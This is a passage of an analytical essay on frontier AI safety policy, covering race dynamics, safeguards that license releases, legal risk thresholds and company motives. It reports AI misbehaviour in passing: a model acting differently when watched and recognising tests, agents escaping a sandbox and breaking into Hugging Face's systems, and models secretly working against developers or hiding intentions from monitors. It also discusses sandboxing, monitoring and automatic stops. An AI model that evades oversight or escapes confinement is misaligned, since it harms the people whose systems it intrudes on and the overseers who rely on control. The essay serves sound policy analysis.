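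The policy's history is also some evidence against complete displacement. Zvi credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, and says that California and New York then put the idea into law. If he is right, one company's partial measure spread to its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and claims it happens partly because other companies copy a safety practice after losing job candidates to Anthropic over it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a company can copy a framework much more easily than a pause.

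Governments make the same objection about rival countries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each side can cite the other as a reason not to slow down, even if an agreement would make both safer.

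Developers mainly reply by asking for rules that bind everyone. Amodei wants legislation that would let the US government block dangerous training and releases. In late November, OpenAI proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models crossed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants these standards so that more cautious companies aren't at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal doesn't specify how the standards would be enforced.

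Both companies have also slowed down without such rules. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also said that its largest planned run was still on hold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* quotes OpenAI's chief executive saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". These pauses show that companies can slow down despite competition, but they lasted weeks, and stopping for a year might be much harder.

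### Safeguards as permission to continue

The false-assurance objection is that a safeguard can also make a company more willing to build or release something dangerous. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi applies this objection to Anthropic as a whole. He argues that by racing to build superintelligence while trying to set a good example, the company encourages others both to race and to copy its safety practices. He thinks those practices are far from good enough, so copying them doesn't make up for the faster race. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall.

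Developers often say that the purpose of a safeguard is to let them continue developing and releasing models. Anthropic's original policy allowed the company to move to the next level of capability once the right protections were in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its new requirements slow down releases but "give us greater confidence to safely move forward". This is sensible if the confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the safeguard may have caused a release that would not otherwise have happened.

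Suppose a model would carry a 4% risk of catastrophe if released without a safeguard and 2% with one, and that the company will certainly release it once the safeguard is ready. The safeguard lowers the risk from 4% to 2% if the company would have released the model anyway, but raises it from zero to 2% if the company would otherwise have held the model back. These effects balance when the chance that the company would have released the model without the safeguard is 50%. A safeguard that removed nine tenths of the risk would lower the overall risk as long as that chance was above 10%.

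The example leaves out rival models and the benefits of a release, but it identifies the most useful evidence, which is how companies act when they get bad results from safety tests. Rodriguez describes a case in which testers found that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. That suggests OpenAI is willing to release a model without much assurance that it is safe, in which case an extra safeguard would probably reduce the risk.

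OpenAI's next decision was to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within the limits of a task. In this case the testing seems to have prevented a release, although Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. These two cases don't show how often safeguards encourage a company to take risks, or what OpenAI would have done without any tests.

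Homeland Security Newswire cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning about self-regulation. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died. The example supports only the narrower claim that safety assurances are dangerous when the company giving them can hide bad results. One remedy is to let outsiders see the evidence.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Outside evaluation can reduce false assurance by finding hidden failures, but it could make that assurance more convincing if it misses them.

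### Reasons for accepting some risk

Supporters of partial measures say that some danger will remain. Amodei argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. In his November essay he grants that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but says the right choices can make them very small. He also calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

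OpenAI argues for combining partial measures because any single one can fail. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that sandboxing, or confining a model to an isolated computer system, should not be its only protection. It now also monitors what models do, trains them to behave well and limits their access. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour. A model that hides its intentions could still defeat both a test of its behaviour and a monitor that reads its reasoning.

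OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, make a similar case for training. They say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed protections including records that agents can't alter and a monitor that can stop a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, so they leave the risks from later use to other measures.

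Some people who doubt predictions of doom also favour modest measures. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts claims that AI might soon act on its own motivations, but accepts that criminals and governments could use it to do terrible damage. It argues that the necessary interventions are usually less sweeping than either the people predicting catastrophe or their critics suggest. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend what they call low-regret policies, which would prepare the United States to slow down AI research if necessary but do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Neither argument assumes that extinction is likely, so these measures can attract support from people who would not fund a campaign for a ban.

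### What the law counts as safe enough

Law and engineering practice also allow some risk to remain. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to reduce risks until the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and go ahead only if a model meets them.

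Neither text gives a maximum probability of catastrophe, and neither do academic definitions of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Two developers could both follow these definitions and accept very different levels of risk.

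Partial reductions in risk also count differently under a legal limit than in a cost-benefit calculation. If the limit were 1%, cutting a risk from 10% to 2% would still leave the system unacceptable. Cutting a risk from 1.1% to 0.9% would make a system acceptable, although it would prevent only a fortieth as much expected harm. A company that cared only about compliance might therefore pay for a small improvement that met the limit and refuse a much larger one that didn't.

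The same limit can also lead companies to spend more. A developer that has cut a risk from 10% to 2% must keep paying for further measures if it wants to release the system, while one that is free to weigh costs against benefits might stop. The result depends on whether the developer thinks it can reach the limit at an acceptable cost and whether a regulator would actually block the release.

Other official proposals are looser or more detailed. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), says it wants to help companies develop good practices and isn't seeking to make them compulsory. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies sort AI systems into hazard levels and specify safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The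 law could then require a partial measure without anyone having to calculate how much it lowered the chance of extinction.

The American proposal also responds to people who think the government can't or shouldn't take on the problem, saying that they seem to have lost faith in the country's ability to do hard things. This loss of faith is similar to perceived futility, but it is doubt about whether the government can act, not about whether a reduction in risk would be worthwhile.

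### Public reasons and private motives

A company's public reasons show which arguments it expects other people to accept, but they may not be why it acted. Alberto notes that readers interpreted Amodei's call for a slowdown in very different ways, including as marketing before Anthropic listed its shares. OpenAI presented its agreements with outside evaluators as a way to improve safety, but also said they supported commitments it had made under a White House accord. It announced the agreements after California sued it, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

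Some stated reasons can be checked against behaviour. If Anthropic dropped its pledge because rivals wouldn't pause, it should support a slowdown that binds them too. Amodei now does, which fits the stated reason. But a company in the lead might also support such a law because it would make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up, an accusation that Amodei acknowledges. Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals would be stronger evidence for the stated reason.

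Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are usually better evidence of its reasons than essays, but they too can have several motives. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its training pauses as an example of its choices for safety. The pauses also followed security incidents that had attracted public attention, and a company might stop training to protect its reputation even if it cared little about catastrophe. Anthropic said it decided on its six-week delay independently of any security incidents.

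Internal records written before a decision would be more useful than the explanations companies published afterwards. Budget requests and minutes could show whether managers rejected a safeguard because they doubted it would work, because a rival was catching up, or because so much risk would remain even with it. California's lawsuit could bring some of OpenAI's records into court.
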